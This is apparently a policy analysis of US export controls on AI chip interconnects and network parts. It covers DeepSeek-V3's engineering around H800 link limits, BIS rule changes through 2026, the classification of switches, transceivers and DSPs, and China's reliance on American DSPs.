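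**DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers.** Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, 32 on each of eight servers, and the router sends every token to eight experts. If those eight were all on different servers, the token would need eight transfers over InfiniBand. To apply the limit, the router adds up the scores of the two experts on each server that suit the token best, then picks the four servers with the highest totals. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs inside. The limit at least halves the maximum number of InfiniBand transfers, but it gives the router less choice of experts.

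**They sent shorter numbers.** Tokens travel to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the data sent on the outward trip. The results come back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. The team also tried a more precise, logarithmic 8-bit format. It worked well in tests on smaller models, but they dropped it because converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100% overhead to the exchange.

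**DeepSeek overlapped nearly all the communication with computation.** Even with the four-server limit, sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the arithmetic, so training would have taken almost twice as long without overlap. DeepSeek wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, in which each GPU handles one forward and one backward micro-batch together. The schedule splits the work on each into small stages and lines them up so that the GPU computes for one micro-batch while it sends data for the other. Micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which also reduces idle time. The main drawback is higher memory use, because each GPU has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters.

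**DeepSeek used some of each chip's processors for communication.** A GPU does its arithmetic on many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132, about 15%, for moving data between InfiniBand and NVLink, adding up the experts' results and converting number formats. Its engineers used low-level instructions to keep this work from interfering with the other 112. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips handle these tasks with separate hardware.

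Restrictions also seem to have limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek split its InfiniBand network into eight parallel networks, one for each GPU in a server. With two layers of switches, this design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Zhao and colleagues do not name the rule. It may have been the October 2023 rule, which stopped further sales of the H800, or the US control on supercomputers, which covered machines with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H800s would have reached that threshold.

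### How much did the slow links cost DeepSeek?

Nobody knows, because no matched run on H100s exists. Published numbers allow a rough check, though. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of training at 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. The speed of each GPU was therefore:

250 × 10^9 × 10^12 ÷ (180,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 TFLOP/s

Meta's H100s sustained about 400 TFLOP/s when they trained Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek's throughput was close to this, but the two runs differ too much to show how much the cap slowed DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's theoretical speed is twice as high as for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently than Meta's dense model. An H100 cluster running DeepSeek's software might have been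 a few percent faster, or much faster.

The cap does not explain all of DeepSeek's adaptations. The US rule slowed NVLink, but the four-server limit reduces traffic on InfiniBand, where DeepSeek had the same 400 Gb/s per GPU as Meta. NVLink had spare capacity. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could pass a token to 3.2 experts on a server in the time InfiniBand took to deliver it there. With eight experts on four servers, NVLink needed to reach an average of only two per server. DeepSeek could have raised the number of experts per token from eight to 13 without increasing communication time.

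A team with H100s would therefore also have had good reason to limit the number of servers each token is sent to and to overlap communication with computation, and would probably have reserved some cores for communication. Of the changes, Zhao and colleagues tie the loss of tensor parallelism most directly to the slower NVLink. A mixture-of-experts model with small experts can do without tensor parallelism more easily than a large dense model can.

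DeepSeek's training run was also fairly small. It took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B, on an eighth as many GPUs. Slow links matter more in bigger clusters, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that a run a hundred times larger could succeed with them.

DeepSeek's V3 training run showed that a capable team could train a strong model on chips with 400 GB/s links. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024. The engineering took unusual skill, but other companies don't have to repeat it, because DeepSeek has published its communication software for anyone to use.

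### Why BIS dropped the test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed its mind more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 came out. In its October 2023 rule, it wrote that it had learned from press reports, public comments and intelligence since the first rule that some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS did not name the chips or publish any measurements, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

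In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would no longer use "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. In the rule itself, however, BIS told one commenter that it "retains this parameter". The press release is right, because the new control thresholds contain no transfer rate.

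Two measures took its place. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old arithmetic score: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern (non-planar) transistors. For data-centre chips, the new 3A090 had two tiers:

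| Tier | A chip falls in it with | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence |

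Meeting the old arithmetic threshold of 4,800 was now enough to place a chip in the upper tier, however slow its links. This immediately put the A800 and H800 in that tier.

The performance density threshold is meant to close a different loophole. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell the customer more of them. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, a density of 6.04. A chip a third of the size, made with the same technology, would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, so it would still fall in the upper tier.

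The density test does part of the job that BIS had given to the link-speed test, which was trying to stop a buyer from assembling a powerful machine out of permitted chips. It restricts efficient small chips themselves, rather than making chips harder to combine. In the same rule, BIS also asked the public for ideas on limiting how many chips a buyer could join together.

### The H20 and the return of link speed

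Nvidia had slowed the links between chips in the H800, but in its next chip for China, the H20, it slowed the arithmetic instead. The H20 performs 148 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 15% of the H100's speed, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both are just low enough to escape the lower tier. Since the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored NVLink to the full 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100.

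An expert interviewed by Reuters and quoted by TechPowerUp compared the H20 with Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the strongest Chinese alternative. The H20 was less than half as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but appeared to have faster links.

A chip like this is poor value for training but good at running finished models. A model that writes text one token at a time does little arithmetic for each byte it moves, so memory and link speeds often limit how fast it runs. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could produce text if exchanges between experts were the main limit. With a 400 Gb/s network card for each GPU, one user could get at most 67 tokens per second. With NVLink joining 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s one-way, as in Nvidia's GB200 rack, the maximum would be about 1,200. These are theoretical limits that no one had tested, and the H20's NVLink is half as fast as the GB200's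 and usually joins only eight GPUs, but they show how much link speed can matter for running a finished model.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Link speed was a criterion again, this time to restrict a chip with fast links but low processing power. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without changing the published thresholds in 3A090. In July the government reversed course, and Nvidia announced that it expected to receive the licences.

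### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to export much more powerful chips to China. BIS would decide case by case, rather than presume refusal, if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with larger and faster memory.

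The rule sets no limit on link speed. The H200 has 900 GB/s of NVLink, more than twice as much as the H800 that BIS banned in 2023. But the exporter does have to declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth in its application, along with its TPP, memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips and confirm that all of these figures except peak power consumption are no higher than declared.

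The test therefore checks that the chips match their description, whatever link speed it gives. Officials could still consider a high link speed when deciding on a particular licence, but exporters can't tell from the rule what speed would be too high.

BIS defines interconnect bandwidth much as it did in 2022, as the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, but it no longer counts links to other chips in the same package. Memory that a chip reaches over its external links may count towards interconnect bandwidth instead of memory bandwidth. Only memory bandwidth has a limit, so a manufacturer could in principle stay under the 6,500 GB/s limit by putting some of the memory at the other end of a fast link. This would be awkward to build, and the laboratory's figures would reveal it, but the numerical limits alone would not prohibit it.

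*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recent change in policy shrinks the performance gap due to export controls from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's arithmetic speed to the H20's. The gap in link speed did not change, because both chips have 900 GB/s links. Links on a Blackwell GPU are twice as fast and those on a Rubin GPU four times as fast, and Nvidia connects these GPUs in groups of 72, while an H200 server usually has eight GPUs.

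### Should link speed become a test again?

The 2022 version, which exempted chips with slow links from control, has little merit. Under it, Nvidia could sell a Blackwell GPU to China without a licence by cutting its links to 400 GB/s, even though the chip's TPP of about 36,000 is far above the 2026 limit. A more sensible proposal would add a ceiling on link speed to the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, so that a chip would have to stay below all three.

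Such a ceiling would be easy to administer. BIS has already defined the figure, exporters declare it and laboratories check it, so the rule would only need to set a limit. It would have covered the H20, which BIS's arithmetic tests missed. As Dally's remark implies, it would also become stricter over time without any new rule, because links get faster. A ceiling of 600 GB/s is two-thirds of an H100's NVLink speed but only a sixth of a Rubin GPU's. The ceiling would also keep permitted chips out of large, fast scale-up networks, which help most with running big mixture-of-experts models.

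The main argument against a link ceiling is that buyers can adapt. They can use DeepSeek's free software, and a company that loses 10 to 30% of its training speed can make up for it with more chips. But a Chinese buyer might not be able to get those chips, because the 2026 rule limits exports of each product to half of the total computing power that US customers have received. A link ceiling would therefore be more effective alongside a firm limit on quantity than it was in 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia could sell as many H800s as it could make.

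A ceiling near 600 GB/s would also not slow the scale-out network, because a 400 Gb/s network card needs only 100 GB/s of a chip's link capacity, counting both directions. A ceiling low enough to slow that traffic would also restrict many ordinary gaming cards, whose PCIe connection alone carries 128 GB/s, unless BIS exempted them. Under a moderate ceiling, manufacturers could put more silicon in each package, where links don't count toward the ceiling, until they reached the TPP limit.

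Another objection to a ceiling on link speed is that it could reduce sales of American chips to Chinese companies, because fast links are one of the few features that made even the weak H20 attractive beside Huawei's chip. That matters if the United States wants to keep those sales, but if it wants to hold back Chinese AI, the same fact is a reason for a ceiling.

Capping the H200's links at 400 GB/s would probably have a modest effect. If the estimates from 2023 are about right, the cap would reduce the chip's training speed by between a tenth and a quarter. By comparison, a Chinese buyer who moves from the H20 to the H200 gets 6.7 times as much arithmetic performance per chip.

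## Do export controls cover switches, optical parts and signal processors?

The US chip thresholds don't apply to network equipment sold on its own. A Chinese company with enough accelerators, wherever they came from, still has to buy switches, transceivers and the chips inside them, and American companies make many of the best ones. *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes optical interconnects as not banned on their own but subject to controls on the systems they join and on how buyers use them.

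TrendForce is right about the ban on optical parts, but the control on use is weaker than it suggests, because the rule on supercomputers leaves out the list entry that best describes a transceiver. InfiniBand switches may need a licence even when exported on their own. Exporters classify their own products, and a manufacturer with the full design could reach a different classification from the one the wording suggests.

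### Equipment that joins computers

The export control entry that most closely matches a cluster's network is ECCN 4A003.g. Its current text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, covers equipment specially designed to aggregate the performance of computers through external links faster than 2.0 GB/s (16 Gb/s) one-way. Each of the 64 ports on NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch runs at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) one-way, 25 times that threshold.

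BIS controls this equipment for national security reasons, and the control applies to China. Licence exceptions exist for shipments worth up to $5,000 and for shipments to a group of mostly friendly countries, but exporters can't use either for China. Exporters to China could once use an exception for civilian buyers, called CIV, which covered 4A003.g according to BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2012). BIS abolished CIV in 2020, so this equipment now needs a licence even if the Chinese buyer is an ordinary company.

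Almost any modern data-centre switch exceeds the speed threshold, so the classification depends on what it means to "aggregate" the performance of computers. An NVLink switch fits that description best, because it lets GPUs read one another's memory and work almost as one machine. An Ethernet switch fits it least. Under the list's method for calculating a computer's performance, exporters do not add up machines connected by a local area network, and another note refers them to the telecom entries for a further check on network equipment. InfiniBand falls between the two. It is a network, but NVIDIA markets it for supercomputers and AI, and advertises that its switches can compute on data passing through them. A cautious exporter would classify an InfiniBand switch under 4A003.g.

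The entry exempts passive equipment such as cables, internal connections such as backplanes, and "network access controllers", which probably include network cards.

Chinese companies have nevertheless obtained InfiniBand. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. The seller may have had a licence or used a different classification, or US rules may not have applied to the switches at all. Nvidia's InfiniBand business came from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020, and a foreign-made switch may fall outside the rules if controlled American content makes up a small enough part of its value. The usual limit is 25%, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

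### Telecom equipment and signal converters

Most optical parts fit ECCN 5A991, the entry for ordinary telecom equipment. It covers digital transmission equipment faster than 45 Mb/s, laser equipment operating at wavelengths above 1,000 nanometres, packet switches, routers, optical switching and single-mode fibre longer than 50 metres. An 800 Gb/s transceiver is nearly 18,000 times faster than the 45 Mb/s threshold, but much of the equipment in any telephone company's network also far exceeds it. These items are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and that control requires a licence for a few heavily sanctioned countries but not for China.

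Coherent's data sheet *800G (2x400 DR4) OSFP Optical Transceiver* describes a typical module, which uses light at around 1,310 nanometres, reaches two kilometres and works with both Ethernet and InfiniBand. An exporter would have trouble placing it in 4A003.g as a component of an InfiniBand switch, because US rules generally don't treat a component as "specially designed" for controlled equipment if it is also used with equipment subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

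An optical circuit switch also fits 5A991, which names optical switching. The technology is controlled more tightly than the switch, because ECCN 5E001 requires a licence to send China the technology for developing or producing optical switches that change a connection in less than a millisecond. Switches with moving mirrors usually take longer than that, but AI clusters can use them because connections in a cluster rarely change. The technology for these switches, which matter most here, would therefore usually fall outside the control.

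The DSP is harder to classify. It contains an analogue-to-digital converter, which samples the incoming signal and turns each measurement into a number. BIS defines the converters it controls by their resolution and sample rate, as a correction in the Federal Register (2020) shows. The lowest resolution controlled is eight bits, at more than 1.3 billion samples per second. A DSP for 100 Gb/s lanes takes over 50 billion samples per second, but its measurements can be coarse because the signal has only four levels. Published designs commonly use six or seven bits, which puts them just below the resolution threshold. An eight-bit version could need a licence for China.

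A DSP that the converter entry doesn't cover may still fall under 3A991.p, the lower tier of the 2022 chip controls. The switch-facing side of an 800 Gb/s DSP alone handles 200 GB/s, counting both directions, which exceeds that tier's 150 GB/s threshold. An exporter could instead classify the DSP as a telecom component under 5A991. Neither entry requires a licence for an ordinary sale to China, but the classification matters if the chip is going into a supercomputer.

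### Complete systems and supercomputers

Network parts inside a server or rack come under the same control as the accelerators. ECCN 4A090 covers any computer or electronic assembly that contains a chip above the limits in 3A090. A Chinese buyer therefore needs a licence for an NVL72 rack, even though most of its cables and switches would not be controlled if sold separately. The same buyer can order separate transceivers for accelerators it already owns.

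BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* goes further, because it applies even to parts that need no licence in an ordinary sale. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a part will be used to build, install, operate, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Because the rule includes repairs, it also covers spare parts for supercomputers already in use.

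BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. Racks 6.5 feet tall covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill that volume. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s reached roughly two-thirds of the threshold, and today's largest clusters exceed it many times over.

However, the rule applies only to products in certain list entries, and 5A991 is not one of them. A seller therefore needs no licence under this rule for transceivers in 5A991, even if it knows they are going into a Chinese supercomputer. InfiniBand switches are not exempt, because the rule covers both 4A003 and 4A994, a catch-all entry that includes equipment for connecting computers at more than 80 MB/s. Whether the rule covers other switches may depend on encryption. A switch that can encrypt traffic usually belongs in 5A002 or 5A992,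 which the rule covers, while a plain Ethernet switch in 5A991 is exempt.

Similarly, the rule covers a DSP if the exporter classifies it under 3A991 but does not cover the same chip if it is classified as a telecom component under 5A991. 4A994 includes electronic assemblies that contain a 3A991.p chip, but only if no other entry describes them. BIS would therefore have difficulty using it to cover finished transceivers, which 5A991 describes fairly well.

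An operator could also stay under the volume threshold by leaving more space between racks, since optical links can cross a whole building. About 375 eight-GPU H800 servers within 6,400 square feet would reach the threshold. Spreading the servers out would make the building cost more, but the cluster could be any size.

Exporters can also ask for more lenient treatment if a foreign product not covered by the rule does the same job. BIS then judges the application case by case instead of presuming it should be denied. That could help sellers of network parts that Chinese companies also make.

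BIS could close some of these gaps quickly. The regulation lets it tell an individual company that exporting any item under US jurisdiction requires a licence, if the risk of supercomputer use is too high. Letters to Broadcom and Marvell could stop most sales of American DSPs to particular Chinese buyers without a new technical definition, but they would bind only those two companies.

### Military uses and named buyers

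Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), suppliers may need a licence to provide chips and "other commodities" for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies, but only if they know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement's examples of these products are advanced chips and systems that contain them, such as servers. It does not mention switches or transceivers among them.

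The warning may matter more for services. It applies to Americans who give any support to such training, so an engineer who tuned the network of a Chinese military-intelligence cluster could need a licence even without shipping anything. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by choosing not to ask questions, because BIS forbids "self-blinding". A separate rule covers military buyers and uses more generally. Marvell, one of the two main DSP makers, tells customers that some of its products may need a licence for China under that rule.

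The Entity List is the most reliable way to stop a sale. If BIS has listed the buyer with a requirement that covers all items under US jurisdiction, the exporter needs a licence for a basic transceiver as well as a switch. For some companies, the requirement also covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In October 2022, BIS applied a broad version of this rule to 28 Chinese organisations that it suspected of supporting supercomputers for nuclear weapons and other military work.

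The list also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of Congress, explains that a listing covers only the named parts of a company and its named subsidiaries. Shortly after the report came out, BIS extended the requirement at the end of September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension until November 2026.

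### Four parts for an unlisted Chinese buyer

Suppose a civilian cloud company in China, with no listed owner and no known military work, orders four products that are subject to US rules. The likely answer for each product follows.

| Product | Likely list entry | Licence for an ordinary data centre? | Licence if the seller knows it is for a supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand switch, 400 Gb/s per port | 4A003.g; otherwise 4A994 or an encryption entry | Yes under 4A003.g; usually no under the others | Yes |
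| 800 Gb/s transceiver | 5A991 | No | No |
| Transceiver DSP | 3A991.p or 5A991 | No, unless its converter has eight bits or more | Yes under 3A991; no under 5A991 |
| Optical circuit switch | 5A991 | No | Probably not |

The last answer is uncertain because of 4A003.g. An optical circuit switch has no data rate of its own, but it "allows" computers to communicate at more than 2.0 GB/s. BIS could argue that 4A003.g covers a switch designed for AI clusters. The manufacturer could reply that the switch is passive equipment because it only redirects light, although it needs power to move its mirrors.

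### What happened to ZTE, Huawei and FiberHome

The United States has cut off three large Chinese makers of network equipment, in each case by acting against the company rather than a type of part.

ZTE's case was the most abrupt. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it for seven years, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE lost access to American processors, software and optical components all at once. Less than a month later it announced that its main operations had stopped. The ban also hurt suppliers such as Acacia Communications, an American maker of optical modules and their DSPs, which had earned about 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE.

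ZTE recovered because the US government lifted the ban in July 2018, after the company agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year and returned to profit in 2019. The ban showed how much ZTE depended on American parts in general, but because it cut them all off at once, nobody can tell how long ZTE would have survived if it had lost only the optical components.

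Huawei had more time to adapt. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but foreign factories could still supply it if their products had little American content. Some American companies also resumed selling it goods they made abroad. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign manufacturers make for Huawei with American technology. CSIS explains that this stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from producing Huawei's designs, because TSMC's factories rely on American equipment.

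The damage was uneven across Huawei's businesses. In 2021 its revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by about half, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, while its revenue from telecom operators fell by only about 7%. Huawei had stockpiled parts and designed many of its own chips, and base stations and optical equipment need fewer advanced chips than phones do. Losing access to advanced chip manufacturing seems to have hurt Huawei much more than losing American optical parts.

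Huawei's sale of Honor also shows how a company can move activity outside export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Chinese government consortium bought Honor in November 2020, and Huawei reportedly transferred research teams and design skills to it. BIS did not list Honor, so it could work with American suppliers again.

The United States added FiberHome, which makes optical fibre and telecom equipment, to the Entity List in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang. FiberHome did not suffer a shutdown like ZTE's. The pandemic closed factories that year in Wuhan, where the company is based, so the listing's effect on its results is hard to isolate. Accelink, a sister company, makes optical components.

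### Could BIS write a control on the parts themselves?

BIS already has a similar rule for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI accelerators. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of memory that moves more than 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. Older versions remain available, but CSIS reports that the maker must sell them directly to the final user, who can't use them for AI. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market, which makes compliance easier to check.

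Switch chips and DSPs would suit this approach best, since both have a measurable speed and a few American companies make most of the advanced ones. The effect of a limit would depend heavily on how BIS measured speed. Coherent's 800 Gb/s module, for example, contains two 400 Gb/s links, so a 500 Gb/s limit would cover it only if BIS counted speed per module rather than per link. A limit on each lane would be harder to avoid, because a maker that used slower lanes would need more lasers and fibres to reach the same total speed. But a DSP control would not cover linear pluggable optics, which have no DSP.

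A limit on switch chips would make clusters more expensive without preventing them. If BIS allowed only chips with up to 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, three layers of them could still connect 65,536 accelerators at full speed. Chips of 102.4 Tb/s, with 256 such ports each, could connect 32,768 accelerators with two layers. The extra layer would require more switches and about six transceivers per accelerator instead of four.

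Optical circuit switches need a different test. BIS could set a maximum number of fibres per switch, but buyers could combine smaller switches, and telecom companies use large ones too. A test of switching time, like the one in 5E001, would catch the fastest switches but miss slower ones that work well for AI. Defining the product by its purpose would avoid both problems, but sellers would then have to find out how each buyer planned to use it.

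It is hard to verify what these parts are used for, because ordinary networks use them too. A Chinese cloud company can use identical transceivers for video streaming, web hosting and AI training, and move them between these uses in minutes. Transceivers are also small and easy to divert. If 1% of the 63 million fast transceivers expected to ship in 2026 were diverted, they would supply a cluster of about 100,000 accelerators, even if each accelerator needed six. BIS has only a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and other Chinese companies had used shell companies to buy restricted chipmaking equipment, which is far larger and easier to trace than transceivers.

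A control on DSPs or switch chips would be one answer to BIS's 2023 request for ideas on limiting how many chips a buyer can connect. The arguments would probably resemble those over accelerators. The Congressional Research Service reports that some want to keep Chinese companies reliant on American products and fear that controls push China to make its own, while others warn that sales help China fill gaps in its technology. Critics of controls also have to explain why continued sales would weaken China's policy of self-reliance. Broadcom and Marvell would have a commercial reason to oppose a DSP control.

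Restricting DSP exports to China would also affect American cloud companies, because Chinese firms assemble many of the transceivers in American clusters and need imported DSPs to do it. BIS dealt with a related problem in 2022 by issuing a temporary licence that let companies keep sending restricted chips to China for assembly and testing if the finished products went to customers elsewhere, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Companies headquartered in China could not use that licence. A similar exemption for DSPs would have to include the Chinese firms Innolight and Eoptolink, and BIS would then have to check that the modules they made for export didn't stay in China.

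## How far do Chinese clusters depend on foreign network parts?

Chinese companies can assemble any transceiver an AI cluster needs, but they import most of the fast chips and many of the lasers inside them. Switches sold under Chinese brands often contain American switch chips. The effect of a cut-off would vary by part, because Chinese factories already make substitutes for some parts, while substitutes for others would require a chipmaking process that US rules have largely kept out of China.

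### Who assembles the transceivers?

Estimates of the Chinese share are close to one another, although they measure different things:

- **Units and revenue, 2025.** Counterpoint Research credits Chinese makers with nearly two-thirds of the world's data-centre transceivers by number and about 60% by revenue. Innolight alone had about 27% of revenue, ahead of Coherent with 17%.
- **Revenue, first quarter of 2026.** The research firm Cignal AI also gives Chinese companies about 60%, in a wider market that includes other data-centre optical components. Innolight's share rose to 34%, from 25% a year earlier.
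- **Capacity, 2026.** I-Connect007, a trade news site, reports an estimate by TrendForce that Chinese companies have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules.

China itself buys much less than this. Crealights Technology's *Global Offering*, the prospectus of a Chinese transceiver maker, puts world sales of transceivers for AI at 71.8 billion yuan in 2025, with Chinese buyers accounting for 16.7 billion, or 23%. If Chinese firms earned 60% of that market too, their sales were about 2.6 times what Chinese buyers spent. According to Counterpoint Research, the leading Chinese makers earn over 90% of their 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s module revenue abroad, mostly from the big American cloud companies.

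China could therefore use its strength in module assembly, and in materials such as indium phosphide, against American clusters. Its own clusters are vulnerable to restrictions on the parts inside the modules, above all the DSPs.

### What makes a DSP hard to build?

Each lane of a typical 800 Gb/s module carries 100 Gb/s as about 53 billion pulses per second. Every pulse arrives blurred into its neighbours. To undo the blur, the DSP measures the signal, multiplies each measurement and several of those around it by a set of weights, and adds up the results:

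corrected value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The DSP keeps adjusting the weights as the temperature and the signal change. Assuming a plausible 20 weights per lane, eight lanes need about 8.5 trillion multiplications per second to process the incoming light alone. The DSP has six or seven watts for all its work. No ordinary digital circuit can switch 53 billion times per second, so dozens of slower copies of the circuit have to divide each lane's measurements among them.

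The converters that take those measurements are analogue circuits, and few engineers can design them at such speeds. The converters must also share a chip with the digital circuits without either interfering with the other. All About Circuits' *Broadcom Unveils 200G Per Lane DSP PHYs to Bolster AI Infrastructure* describes a chip with eight 200 Gb/s lanes that also includes the laser drivers, which used to be a separate component.

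A finer manufacturing process reduces the energy that each multiplication uses. Process names such as 7 nm no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip, but a lower number still means smaller and more efficient transistors. Marvell began volume shipments of the first 800 Gb/s DSP, made on a 7 nm process, in March 2022 (Marvell, 2022). The newest chips for 1.6 Tb/s modules use 3 nm, including the one described in *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026). Broadcom and Marvell rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips. Like Broadcom and Marvell, the smaller suppliers MaxLinear and Credo are American, so a US ban could cover almost the whole open market.

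### Could Chinese companies make their own?

There is little public evidence about Chinese DSPs. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, makes optical DSPs for Huawei's own equipment, and several smaller firms offer chips for slower modules. Module makers' purchases are more informative, and in August 2026 Counterpoint Research still described Innolight and Eoptolink as dependent on Broadcom and Marvell.

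Innolight has the money and the motive to reduce its reliance on American DSPs. Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing* reports that the company planned to spend 10% of the HK$55 billion it hoped to raise on making its supply chain more resilient and another 15% on supply-chain investments and acquisitions, about $1.75 billion in total. Innolight's continued use of American DSPs suggests that no Chinese one is yet good enough at 800 Gb/s and above, although American customers may also insist on chips they know. A Chinese 800 Gb/s DSP that reached volume production at the end of 2026 would be almost five years behind Marvell's.

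US rules on foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) affect some Chinese chip designers more than others. Huawei has been unable to use TSMC since 2020 and depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest processes. Instead, it makes chips of roughly the 7 nm class, and some slightly finer, by using older machines to expose the same layer several times. This method costs more and produces more defective chips.

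A Chinese designer that is not on the Entity List has more options. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or finer is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an approved company packages it. A transceiver DSP should have far fewer, so a start-up could still have one made at TSMC. But BIS could stop this by adding the start-up to the Entity List. It could also restrict design software, as it did for several weeks in 2025.

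An 800 Gb/s DSP made entirely in China looks feasible, since Marvell's first DSP at that speed used a 7 nm process, but it would compete with accelerators for SMIC's limited capacity. Suppose that a DSP measures 50 square millimetres, an accelerator chip measures 650, and half the chips on each wafer work. Four DSPs for each of 100,000 accelerators would then take about 600 wafers, compared with about 2,400 for the accelerators. These estimates rest on assumed sizes and yield, but they suggest that SMIC could spare the capacity.

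Many Chinese clusters also don't need the fastest DSPs. Counterpoint Research reports that controls on accelerators have limited Chinese cloud companies to networks of 100 and 400 Gb/s. The first DSPs for 400 Gb/s modules used a 16 nm process, which SMIC can roughly match. At 1.6 Tb/s, a Chinese DSP would probably run too hot unless SMIC's processes improve.

### Ways round a DSP shortage

The most obvious response is to leave out the DSP. A linear pluggable module keeps only simple amplifiers, which don't need an advanced chipmaking process, and uses much less power. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* describes a design that uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit, or 0.8 watts at 800 Gb/s. An ordinary module draws 16 to 17 watts. Adtran plans to start production in early 2027.

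Linear modules achieve these savings but have a shorter reach and are less reliable. In an ordinary link, each module cleans up the signal before passing it on, but in a linear link the chip at the far end has to correct the accumulated distortion from both circuit boards, both modules and the fibre. Linear modules therefore work best over short, clean links, typically up to 500 metres and at most about two kilometres with 100 Gb/s lanes. A slightly dirty connector that a DSP could compensate for may cause repeated errors, and technicians lose the diagnostic readings that a DSP provides. The margin is even smaller at 200 Gb/s per lane, and Gazettabyte reports doubts that linear modules will suit the next speed.

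Linear optics also make the operator more dependent on good switch chips, because the SerDes at either end have to do the signal processing that a DSP would otherwise do. A Chinese company that could still buy Broadcom's switch chips could use linear optics as a reasonable way round a ban on DSPs. If the United States cut off both, Chinese switch chips would need SerDes good enough to drive the links without DSPs.

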